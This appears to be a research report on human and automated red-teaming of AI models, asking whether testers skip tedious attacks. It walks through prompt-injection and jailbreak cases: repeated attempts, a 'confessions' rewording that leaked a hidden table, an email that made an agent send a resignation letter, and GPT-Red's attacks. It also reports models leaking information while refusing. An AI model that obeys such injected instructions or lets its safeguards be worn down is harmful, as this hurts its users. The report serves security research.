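Mulla and colleagues used the timing, number and content of messages to judge whether a program had sent them. They report that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as 3–5%. The 5.2% seems to be a share of user-challenge pairs, each of which is one person's work on one challenge.

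| How the person worked | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Both by hand and with a program | 187 | 63.1% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |

Counting the mixed approach as automated gives the paper's main comparison, 69.5% against 47.6%.

People who automated did not choose easier challenges. If they had solved each challenge at the same rate as people working by hand, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly the average for manual work. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though few people had tried it on many of them.

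Stronger or more persistent users may have chosen automation, and that is much harder to rule out. Mulla and colleagues did not control for skill, and someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than the average user. They also counted sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual, so a person who tried twice and gave up would normally count as a failure of manual work. The difference of 22 percentage points therefore combines the effect of automation with differences between the people who used it and those who didn't. Randomly assigning users to a method would separate the two.

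Working by hand was often sensible, because successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. But few people automated the hard challenges either. In one called turtle, users had to make a chatbot run unauthorized commands. About 95% of users worked by hand, and only 8% of them succeeded. Of the roughly four who automated it, three succeeded.

In another challenge, popcorn, the chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table called "concessions". One user's program failed 613 times, then asked for "confessions" and described the request as safe. The chatbot refused but listed the hidden table's contents in the same reply. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after dozens of attempts. That seems likely, but it doesn't show how much repetition alone contributed.

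Testers seem to leave laborious attacks untried, and some of those attacks work. However, many of the challenges used old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these success rates are weak evidence about models in 2026. Some users may also have skipped these attacks because they couldn't program, although Crucible supplied example code.

Professional testers gave a different reason for working by hand. Eleven of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, and several complained that the tools performed poorly or didn't fit their needs. One tester who needed a lot of misinformation had ChatGPT write many versions of each false story, and the whole team adopted the method. These testers seem willing to automate more if the tools improve.

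Paying testers per conversation can even encourage tedious attacks. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for insults again and again, changing only the target and the first letter, because this took little thought and let them finish more paid conversations per hour.

### Does distress change what gets tested?

To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, a tester may have to write like a racist and then read the result. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that playing such a role can do harm that merely reading the material does not. They cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. Participants showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and showed some stress even when she communicated only by text. Testers have reported guilt, nightmares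 and intrusive thoughts.

*AURA* (2024), a study of people who moderate content or test AI, found that the better they were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. This gives the best testers a reason to hold back. But the finding is about how people felt, and they may have carried on anyway.

Some testers report little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers in Anthropic's exercise rated how upset the work made them at 0.31 on average, and how ashamed at 0.24. Only 15 people answered, and they could preview a conversation and skip it. The workers who wrote the attacks also reported enjoying the task, but they were free to avoid any topic they found unpleasant. Avoidance may therefore partly explain the low distress.

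Attacks involving child abuse, self-harm or animal cruelty were less common than attacks involving discrimination. Workers may have avoided upsetting topics, or insults may just have been easier to think of.

One company in Ren and colleagues' interviews continued tests involving AI-generated pornography even though they distressed some testers. Men who were uncomfortable with the material moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. The company may have lost experienced testers this way.

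*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes that research as limited. There is reasonable evidence that testing can upset people, but only weak evidence that testers avoid topics because of it. None of these studies shows that models fail more often on the topics that upset testers most.

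### When a successful test is a crime

Testers can check for most harmful outputs by asking a model to produce them, but sexual images of children are an exception. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law forbids deliberately generating such images, so developers either test a harmless substitute or avoid the subject. Hotlines that receive reports of abuse are allowed to hold the images but not generate new ones. Police can legally do both, but often lack the money or technical skill to test models.

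As a harmless substitute, Kale and colleagues trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, but none of blond people in glasses. The models could still produce the combination. A model that has learned about children and about adult nudity might similarly combine the two without training on abuse images. The experiment suggests that removing illegal images from training data may not be enough, but it can't show whether a particular company's filters would stop a determined user.

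The law deters testers from checking whether models will produce child sexual abuse material. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, quotes David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, who said they would do more red-teaming if possible, "but we don't", because it is so uncertain which parts are legally risky. Arkansas exempts such testing from its state law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal law. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* also found that legal risk was hindering tests at mainstream AI companies. Some testing continues, and Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation.

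Models also fail in this area. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Many such images come from open models, which offenders can adapt to make them, so better testing before release might not have prevented them. But people also used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make large numbers of abuse images, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

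It is unclear whether fear of the law contributed to Grok's failure. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, responded to the failure by calling for congressional hearings on legal protection for testers. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change, but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. If xAI has little interest in safety, legal protection would have made little difference.

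Britain has done more than the US to protect testers, who also risked prosecution there because making or possessing AI-generated abuse images is a crime. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new defense under which a minister can permit chosen organizations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the defense could also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming.

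The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but no company can begin testing under it until the minister makes regulations and authorizes the testers. In August 2026, its official text still marked a related new crime, making or possessing an abuse-image generator, as not yet in force.

*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to judge whether someone has adapted an image model to produce abuse material without generating any images. This could also spare investigators from looking at such images. But *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (November 2026) still lists testing without generation as an open problem. The method is also designed to find models adapted for abuse, not to test whether clever wording can get past an ordinary chatbot's safeguards.

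### Company rules and awkward results

Company rules can discourage tests that break no criminal law. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that these rules bar outside researchers from trying to break the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to study threats to national security, and that researchers who try risk legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 asking for protection. This is good evidence that outsiders have a reason to avoid such tests, but it does not show that models fail more in the areas they would have tested.

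Employees face a different kind of pressure, because a successful attack makes their colleagues look bad. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees was on a team that attacked a weather-forecasting system by getting into the back end and pausing the sensors that supplied data to its AI. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders ought to win.

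In the weather case, testing ended because the system had failed. This is closer to the original hypothesis than most of the evidence about distress, but it rests on one person's account, and the reluctance came from the managers, not the testers.

### Who is missing from the test teams?

Teams can also miss failures because of who is on them, even if nobody avoids anything. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most testing is only in English and that most staff testers know little about other languages and cultures. All of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were in the US. Of the 115 who answered a survey, none was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. Ren and colleagues' 17 interviewees were aged 19 to 35, and 15 were men. Most of Crucible's users came from Singapore and the US, partly because of events and publicity in particular countries.

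These figures describe the testers and do not show that models fail more often in the languages and cultures missing from that group. A fair comparison would use the same attacks in several languages, with equally fluent people writing them and judging the replies.

Test teams also tend to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users who are confused, impatient or upset. One company in Ren and colleagues' study recruited especially aggressive customers to join its tests. Few of the study's interviewees had used research on ordinary users to decide what to look for.

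One developer who did work with users was building a therapy chatbot. Psychologists had helped design and test it, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when it sent them standard psychological questionnaires, and long ones made some of them anxious. The team shortened the questionnaires. This case provides evidence of both the missing perspective and the failure. The psychologists were used to patients answering such questions from a person, and they had not been avoiding anything.

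## How far does repetition alone get an attacker?

Testers have limited time, so they rarely repeat one kind of attack thousands of times, but an attacker can do this with a short program. Repetition is the clearest example of a behavior that is tedious for people but easy to automate. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much it should achieve.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an attack works with probability p each time, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

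1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who keeps repeating an attack that rarely works will almost certainly succeed eventually. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and more than 99% after 500.

Testers can use the same formula to work out how high the success rate could still be when every attempt fails. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. So after 1,000 failures and no successes, testers can rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

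Testers who see no successes in 1,000 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 0.03%, because at that rate all 1,000 attempts would fail 74% of the time. But an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9997^10,000) of succeeding at least once. At one attempt a minute, that would take a person 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, though a program can make many attempts at once.

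Willison (2026) comments on a real case in which 6,000 attempts at *prompt injection* failed. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. By the shortcut, the success rate was at most 0.05%. Willison still advised against using AI where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The 0.05% limit applies only to attacks like the ones people tried.

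### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working, but in practice some targets are much weaker than others. The table compares two groups of targets in which attempts work 1% of the time on average. In the first group, an attempt has a 1% chance of working on every target. In the second, it has a 10% chance on a tenth of the targets and never works on the rest.

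| Attempts on each target | Targets broken if all are equally weak | Targets broken if a tenth are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |

With unequal targets, the curve flattens at 10%, because more attempts only break the weak targets again. In general, the share of targets broken is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k across them. Using the average p in the formula never gives a lower share, so the formula tends to overestimate how many targets repetition breaks when the targets vary.

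By contrast, an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the attack can have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so success can rise faster than the formula predicts. Programs trained to adapt this way do more than repeat an attack.

Repeated attempts also make detection more likely, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 points out. Suppose an attack works 0.1% of the time, and the defender notices 1% of failures and permanently blocks the attacker each time. Across many attackers, about one in every 1,000 attempts succeeds and ten get an attacker blocked. Only about one attacker in 11 would therefore succeed before being blocked, even if they were all willing to keep trying indefinitely.

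An attacker can partly avoid this by targeting a different person with each attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could affect every AI agent that summarizes it. If a thousand agents each had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the hidden instruction, the attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though no user would see more than one attempt. An email provider might still notice the thousand copies.

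### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Most of the published figures on repeated attempts come from Anthropic. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that only Anthropic showed how success rose with the number of attempts.

The table below compares measured success with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from the Fable 5.1 system card. The security company Gray Swan ran all the tests. It used a different benchmark for Opus 4.5, so the first row is not comparable with the others.

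| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 10 attempts, predicted | Most attempts tested | Most attempts, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% (15 attempts) | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% (15 attempts) | 1.5% |

Repetition helped the attacker a great deal in every row, but less than it would have if attempts were independent. If attempts against Opus 4.5 were independent, 100 would almost never all fail, but they did 37% of the time. The differences for the newer models are small, and rounding could explain some of them. For example, in another Gray Swan test, the attack success rate against Mythos 5 was 0.1% after one attempt and 4.8% after 100. The formula predicts 9.5% from a rate of exactly 0.1%, but only 4.9% from a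 rate of 0.05%, which also rounds to 0.1%.

Repetition still works well against many models from other companies. Anthropic reports that in the test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded against most of these models between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 attempts, and against the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% of the time. The comparison with Claude may be slightly uneven, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with filters that sent some requests to an older model, and the other models may or may not have had extra safeguards. The test also used attacks that had already worked on several models, so a more inventive attacker might do better against any of the models tested.

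### A few weak scenarios

An *attack success rate* can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and the two can be very different. Anthropic gives both for Mythos 5 in tests where attackers could retry each scenario. The results below are without extra safeguards. The last column shows how many scenarios the attackers would have broken if attempts were independent and every scenario were equally easy to break.

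| What the agent was doing | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 24 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 11 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 125 |

The successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, except in browsing, where attackers succeeded in just over half. In the coding test, 36 of 8,000 attempts (0.45%) succeeded, all in eight scenarios. The success rate in those eight was about 2.25%, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 32. This looks much more like the unequal targets in the earlier example than the equal ones.

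Withstanding 200 attempts each doesn't prove that those 32 scenarios are safe. When Anthropic repeated the coding test with extra safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase came from scenarios that withstood all 200 attempts in the first test and were broken once in 200 in the second. The safeguards probably didn't cause the increase, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size. By the shortcut, 200 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%.

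The kind of task matters too. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of working, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, so every attempt probably failed in the other three.

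For the browsing test, Anthropic developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in all 129 scenarios. Because the attacks had been prepared in advance, this is good evidence that repeating them would fail, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop new ones.

### Long prompts and long conversations

Researchers found that persistence could also defeat the safeguards that stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that success against models of the time kept rising as attackers resampled answers up to 10,000 times. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that very long prompts could weaken a model's safeguards, and that longer prompts generally worked better.

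Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation, even when nobody is attacking. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on.

Later measurements from Anthropic show a large difference between single messages and conversations on some subjects. These are the results for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5:

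| Subject and setting | Harmless replies to a single message | Appropriate handling of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, model alone | 99.3% | 58% |
| Suicide and self-harm, on Claude.ai | 99.95% | 96% |
| Child safety, model alone | 100% | 88% |
| Child safety, on Claude.ai | 100% | 96% |

The two columns measure different things, so they don't show that the model's judgment on suicide gets much worse as a conversation continues. A reply can be harmless without being an appropriate way to handle someone in distress. The 58% figure also has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could put the same request at the start of some conversations and after many harmless messages in others, then score all the replies the same way.

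On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model also receives standing instructions on how to handle these subjects. The instructions raised its score for conversations about suicide from 58% to 96%, so the model could respond well in long exchanges but often didn't without them.

The September 2026 tests are closer to an attacker wearing a model down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, generally kept refusing when a user repeatedly reworded the same harmful request. In one conversation, the user kept asking for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. The model never supplied the list, but while declining, it described how someone could make one. The user got part of what they wanted by persisting, though we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

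### Old flaws in software

In software security, human tedium may have left real holes for decades. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search for unknown flaws that Anthropic carried out with an earlier model in the same family. It worked as follows:

1. The model ranked the files in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw.
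2. Many copies of the model each examined a different file, starting with the most promising, and ran the program to test their suspicions.
3. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.
4. Security professionals confirmed the most serious ones before Anthropic told the people who maintained the program.

The model found thousands of serious flaws, including these three:

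| Program | Age of flaw | What an attacker could do | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security | 27 years | Crash a machine from a distance | 1,000 runs, under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg, which many services use to process video | 16 years | Crash the program | Several hundred runs, about $10,000 |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | 17 years | Take full control of some servers over the internet | Several hours, hundreds of files |

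The searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg also found other flaws, so the cost per flaw was lower than the table suggests. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker or defender therefore has to pay for the failed runs too, though the average run cost under $20.

The FreeBSD case somewhat supports the idea that people had skipped dull work. Carlini and colleagues write that models can search nearly every important file, including those that people would skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before." A file goes unchecked if everyone assumes this. But people who skip a file for this reason are misjudging what others have done as much as avoiding tedium, and Carlini and colleagues did not ask FreeBSD's developers why they missed the flaw.

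FFmpeg is a harder case for the hypothesis. The program divides each video frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, but if a frame has 65,536, the program can't distinguish a real slice from an empty place. People had tested FFmpeg heavily with *fuzzers*, programs that generate millions of random files and watch for crashes. The fuzzers missed the flaw for 16 years, so repetition wasn't enough without some understanding of which strange file to try.

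Comparisons between two models, neither of which gets bored, also suggest that ability mattered more than repetition. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In another test, each model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6's best result was one moderately serious crash.

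### Defenses that work by being tedious

Some security measures work by adding so many dull steps to an attack that most attackers give up. Carlini and colleagues warn that these measures may become much weaker, because models run at large scale get through such steps quickly. They recommend reconsidering measures that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible" and continuing to rely on hard barriers.

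This seems right in principle. In the model of effort from the start of the report, a defense of this kind makes an attack take more effort without changing its chance of success, so it stops working when the effort falls. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview turned one known Linux flaw into full control of a machine in half a day for under $1,000, and a harder one in under a day for under $2,000. Experts told them that some of the model's other attacks would have taken weeks to write. Allodi and colleagues attributed criminals' preference for old attacks to the large effort of building new ones, so criminals should start exploiting new flaws sooner as that effort falls.

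The warning is still a prediction. The most direct test would be to measure how long an attack takes with and without a particular tedious defense, and Carlini and colleagues did not do this. In the FreeBSD attack, the server ignored requests from anyone who did not know certain details about it. Guessing them could have taken up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) attempts, or about 50 days at 1,000 guesses a second. Mythos Preview avoided nearly all of this guessing, as a clever person might have, by finding a way to get most of the information from the server itself.

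It can also be difficult to tell which defenses are hard barriers. One defense that Carlini and colleagues count as a hard barrier puts the kernel, the core of an operating system, at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker who can change the kernel's memory doesn't know where to make the change. On Linux, Mythos Preview got around this by using one flaw to learn the location and another to make the change. Neither flaw was enough alone, but an attacker willing to look for both could get past the defense.

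Linux also provides the best evidence that repetition has limits. Carlini and colleagues ran several thousand scans of its kernel. The model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defense prevented it from turning any of them into a working remote attack. Every scan used the same model against the same defenses, so the scans were not independent attempts, and another few thousand might well have failed for the same reason. When the model started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, however, it produced nearly a dozen attacks that combined two to four flaws to gain full control.

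Reducing the effort an attack takes may also matter more for familiar attacks than for new kinds. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging over the next two years. It expected the threat to come from improvements to existing methods. One would expect this if effort had limited how often people used known attacks, but it was a forecast, made more than two years before Mythos Preview.

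## Do automated attackers find what people miss?

OpenAI's automated attackers have found ways to manipulate AI agents that its human testers missed. This could be because programs don't get bored, but these attackers also had more feedback, computing power and practice than the testers. In other tests, people found attacks that automated attackers missed.

### How a model learns to attack

A language model can learn to attack another one by repeating four steps:

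1. The attacker receives a goal, such as getting an AI agent to send a private file to a stranger, and proposes a message that might achieve it.
2. It tries the message on a copy of the target and observes what the target does.
3. It revises the message and tries again until it is satisfied or runs out of attempts.
4. A checker decides whether the final message worked. If so, the attacker earns a reward, and training makes it more likely to do similar things in future.

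Revising an attack works better than repeating it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave a model with no special training in attacking the same number of attempts under two conditions. The model either made each attempt independently or saw the result of each one before writing the next. It succeeded on more test cases when it saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

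OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained in this way. The attacker targeted the agent in the Atlas browser, which can click and type for a user. In one example, the attacker put hidden instructions in an email. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's CEO a resignation letter instead.

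Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI reports that the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. The company then trained the agent to resist them and released the new version to all Atlas users.

This is good evidence that the attacker found things people had missed, but not that people had avoided them. OpenAI did not say how many people had tested the agent or for how long. The attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so some of the attacker's strategies may have been hard to find without it.

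### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and trained it alongside a varied group of defenders. A round of training went as follows:

1. A defender began an ordinary task, such as searching the web or writing code.
2. GPT-Red received a goal and control of one thing that an outsider could plausibly change, such as the body of an email.
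3. It tested attacks on the defender, then submitted one. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules.
4. The defender read the attack and carried on. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earned one for resisting it and finishing the task.

The defender also had to finish its task, so it could not win by refusing to do anything. In smaller experiments with the same method, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the corresponding stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model.

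OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, with people on a copy of a public contest, using GPT-5.1 as the target. The attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and people in 13%. It had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

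Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and had them attack a coding agent in ten new scenarios. The models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Neither model gets bored, so GPT-Red's advantage clearly came from its training, not from greater patience.

### What do the 84% and 13% compare?

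Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on the contest scenarios too, which gives a rough idea of where GPT-Red's advantage came from.

| Attacker | Could test attacks on the target first | Specially trained to attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | No | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | No | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | No | Significantly higher |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | 84% |

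With only one try, the model did about as well as people. It did better than they did once it could test and revise its attacks. People find it tedious to revise an attack many times, which may explain part of the model's improvement over them, but the model also got new information from each attempt. GPT-Red relied heavily on repeated attempts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as running far more attacks than any team could by hand.

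The human attackers worked under quite different conditions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. About 3.2% of the attempts worked. Participants chose which scenarios to attack and when to give up, and they didn't know which model they were attacking. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds, so participants had less time to attack it.

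The 13% probably describes how often a typical human attack succeeded, rather than the best that anyone managed or the share of scenarios that people broke as a group. Wallace and colleagues call it an average success rate. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues collected successful attacks, with at most nine for each model in each scenario. The collection includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, so people broke that model in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about 32%, although OpenAI's copy of the contest may have differed from the original.

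People also found and used the class of attack that GPT-Red is best known for discovering, in which untrusted text is disguised as something the model trusts. In OpenAI's tests, this worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. Wallace and colleagues say it was new when an early version of GPT-Red found it, but contestants used the same class of attack in nearly 14,000 attempts. Its 4.3% success rate was the highest of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. It isn't clear whether people or GPT-Red found it first.

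The rarer strategies did not work unusually well when people tried them, which is evidence against the idea that reluctance kept people from using strong attacks. About 2,300 attempts repeated an instruction several times, and 3.5% of them worked, close to the average. About 1,150 used emotional appeals, which some people might find embarrassing, and only 1.6% of those worked. However, these categories describe what an attack contained, not how much work went into it, so someone who spent a week adjusting one sentence would not be counted as using a rare strategy.

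### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give people and machines the same scenarios, number of attempts and information about the target, including any access to its private reasoning.

Researchers would randomly assign people to work by hand, to use a tool that writes and sends variations of an attack, or to work by hand for a much larger prize. The Crucible study lacked this random assignment. An untrained model and a trained attacker would face the same limits as the people.

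If tedium holds people back, those working by hand for the ordinary prize should leave many of their attempts unused, and the other two groups should do better. If people use all their attempts and still do worse than the machine, the machine is probably better at writing attacks.

Plotting success against the number of attempts would help distinguish the two. Suppose people and the machine both break 20% of scenarios within 50 attempts. Most people then stop, but the machine continues and has broken 40% by the 200th attempt. Its advantage comes from continuing, although it might also be better than people at using the extra attempts. Results from the group with the larger prize would help show whether it is, if the prize persuades them to continue.

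Such a test would be fairly expensive. Making 200 attempts at each of 20 scenarios by hand would take a person about 67 hours, at a minute per attempt. At $30 an hour, that comes to about $2,000 per person, before any prizes. Equalizing practice would be harder, since nobody can practice as much as GPT-Red did.

### When people beat automated attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses for language models. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which often used fixed lists of old attacks. Attacks adapted to each defense worked more than 90% of the time against most of them.

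Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants. In 29 scenarios, they compared the participants with an automated search that used a language model to keep rewriting the most promising attacks. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts at each.

Comparing hundreds of people with one run of a search program favors the people. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. All three may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest also gave higher scores to shorter attacks, which discouraged people from trying very long ones.

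The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, so a program that can run indefinitely can still stop finding better attacks. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model with no special training in attacking. GPT-Red would probably have done much better, and the two results don't conflict.

### Does self-play between models leave gaps?

Self-play left gaps in game programs because each side practiced only against what the other did. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar problem in early experiments with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others.

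They also checked whether attackers forgot old skills. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. This is encouraging, but the defenders all came from the same training run, so the test can't reveal a weakness that neither side explored. Attackers and defenders developed from similar models might also share blind spots, much as both copies of KataGo misjudged rings in self-play, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

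The rules of the exercise also exclude some attacks. GPT-Red could usually change only one message or a small set of files, and it has had less training on images, long conversations and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to help with forbidden requests. In the jailbreak exercises, Wallace and colleagues rejected any attack that did not resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This helped stop GPT-Red from exploiting flaws in the scoring, but it may also have kept it from learning strategies that ordinary users would never bother with.

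### Attacks on GPT-5.6 and later models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose largest version is GPT-5.6 Sol. After training, GPT-5.6 did well against most attacks it had encountered before and less well against some new ones. Indirect prompt injections are hidden, while in direct ones the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

| Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (Sol) | 0.05% |
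| GPT-Red's indirect injections on the copy of the contest | Under 4% |
| Known attacks involving web search and other tools (Sol) | 9% |
| Difficult attacks and tasks kept out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the contest | 0% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports success against GPT-Red as a share of attempts, not scenarios. At a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

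The 0.05% was also measured against a familiar attacker. The repaired versions of KataGo beat the adversaries they had trained against, then lost to new ones. The fourth row of the table is a better guide to how GPT-5.6 handles unfamiliar attacks, although scoring errors made a perfect result impossible for any model. The last row is weak evidence because people wrote those attacks for older models.

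Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, carried out the closest thing to a fresh attack on GPT-5.6. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI's own automated search for these used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The best attack it found initially worked 10% of the time, and new safeguards reduced this to zero. Even so, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the Institute expected to find more like them.

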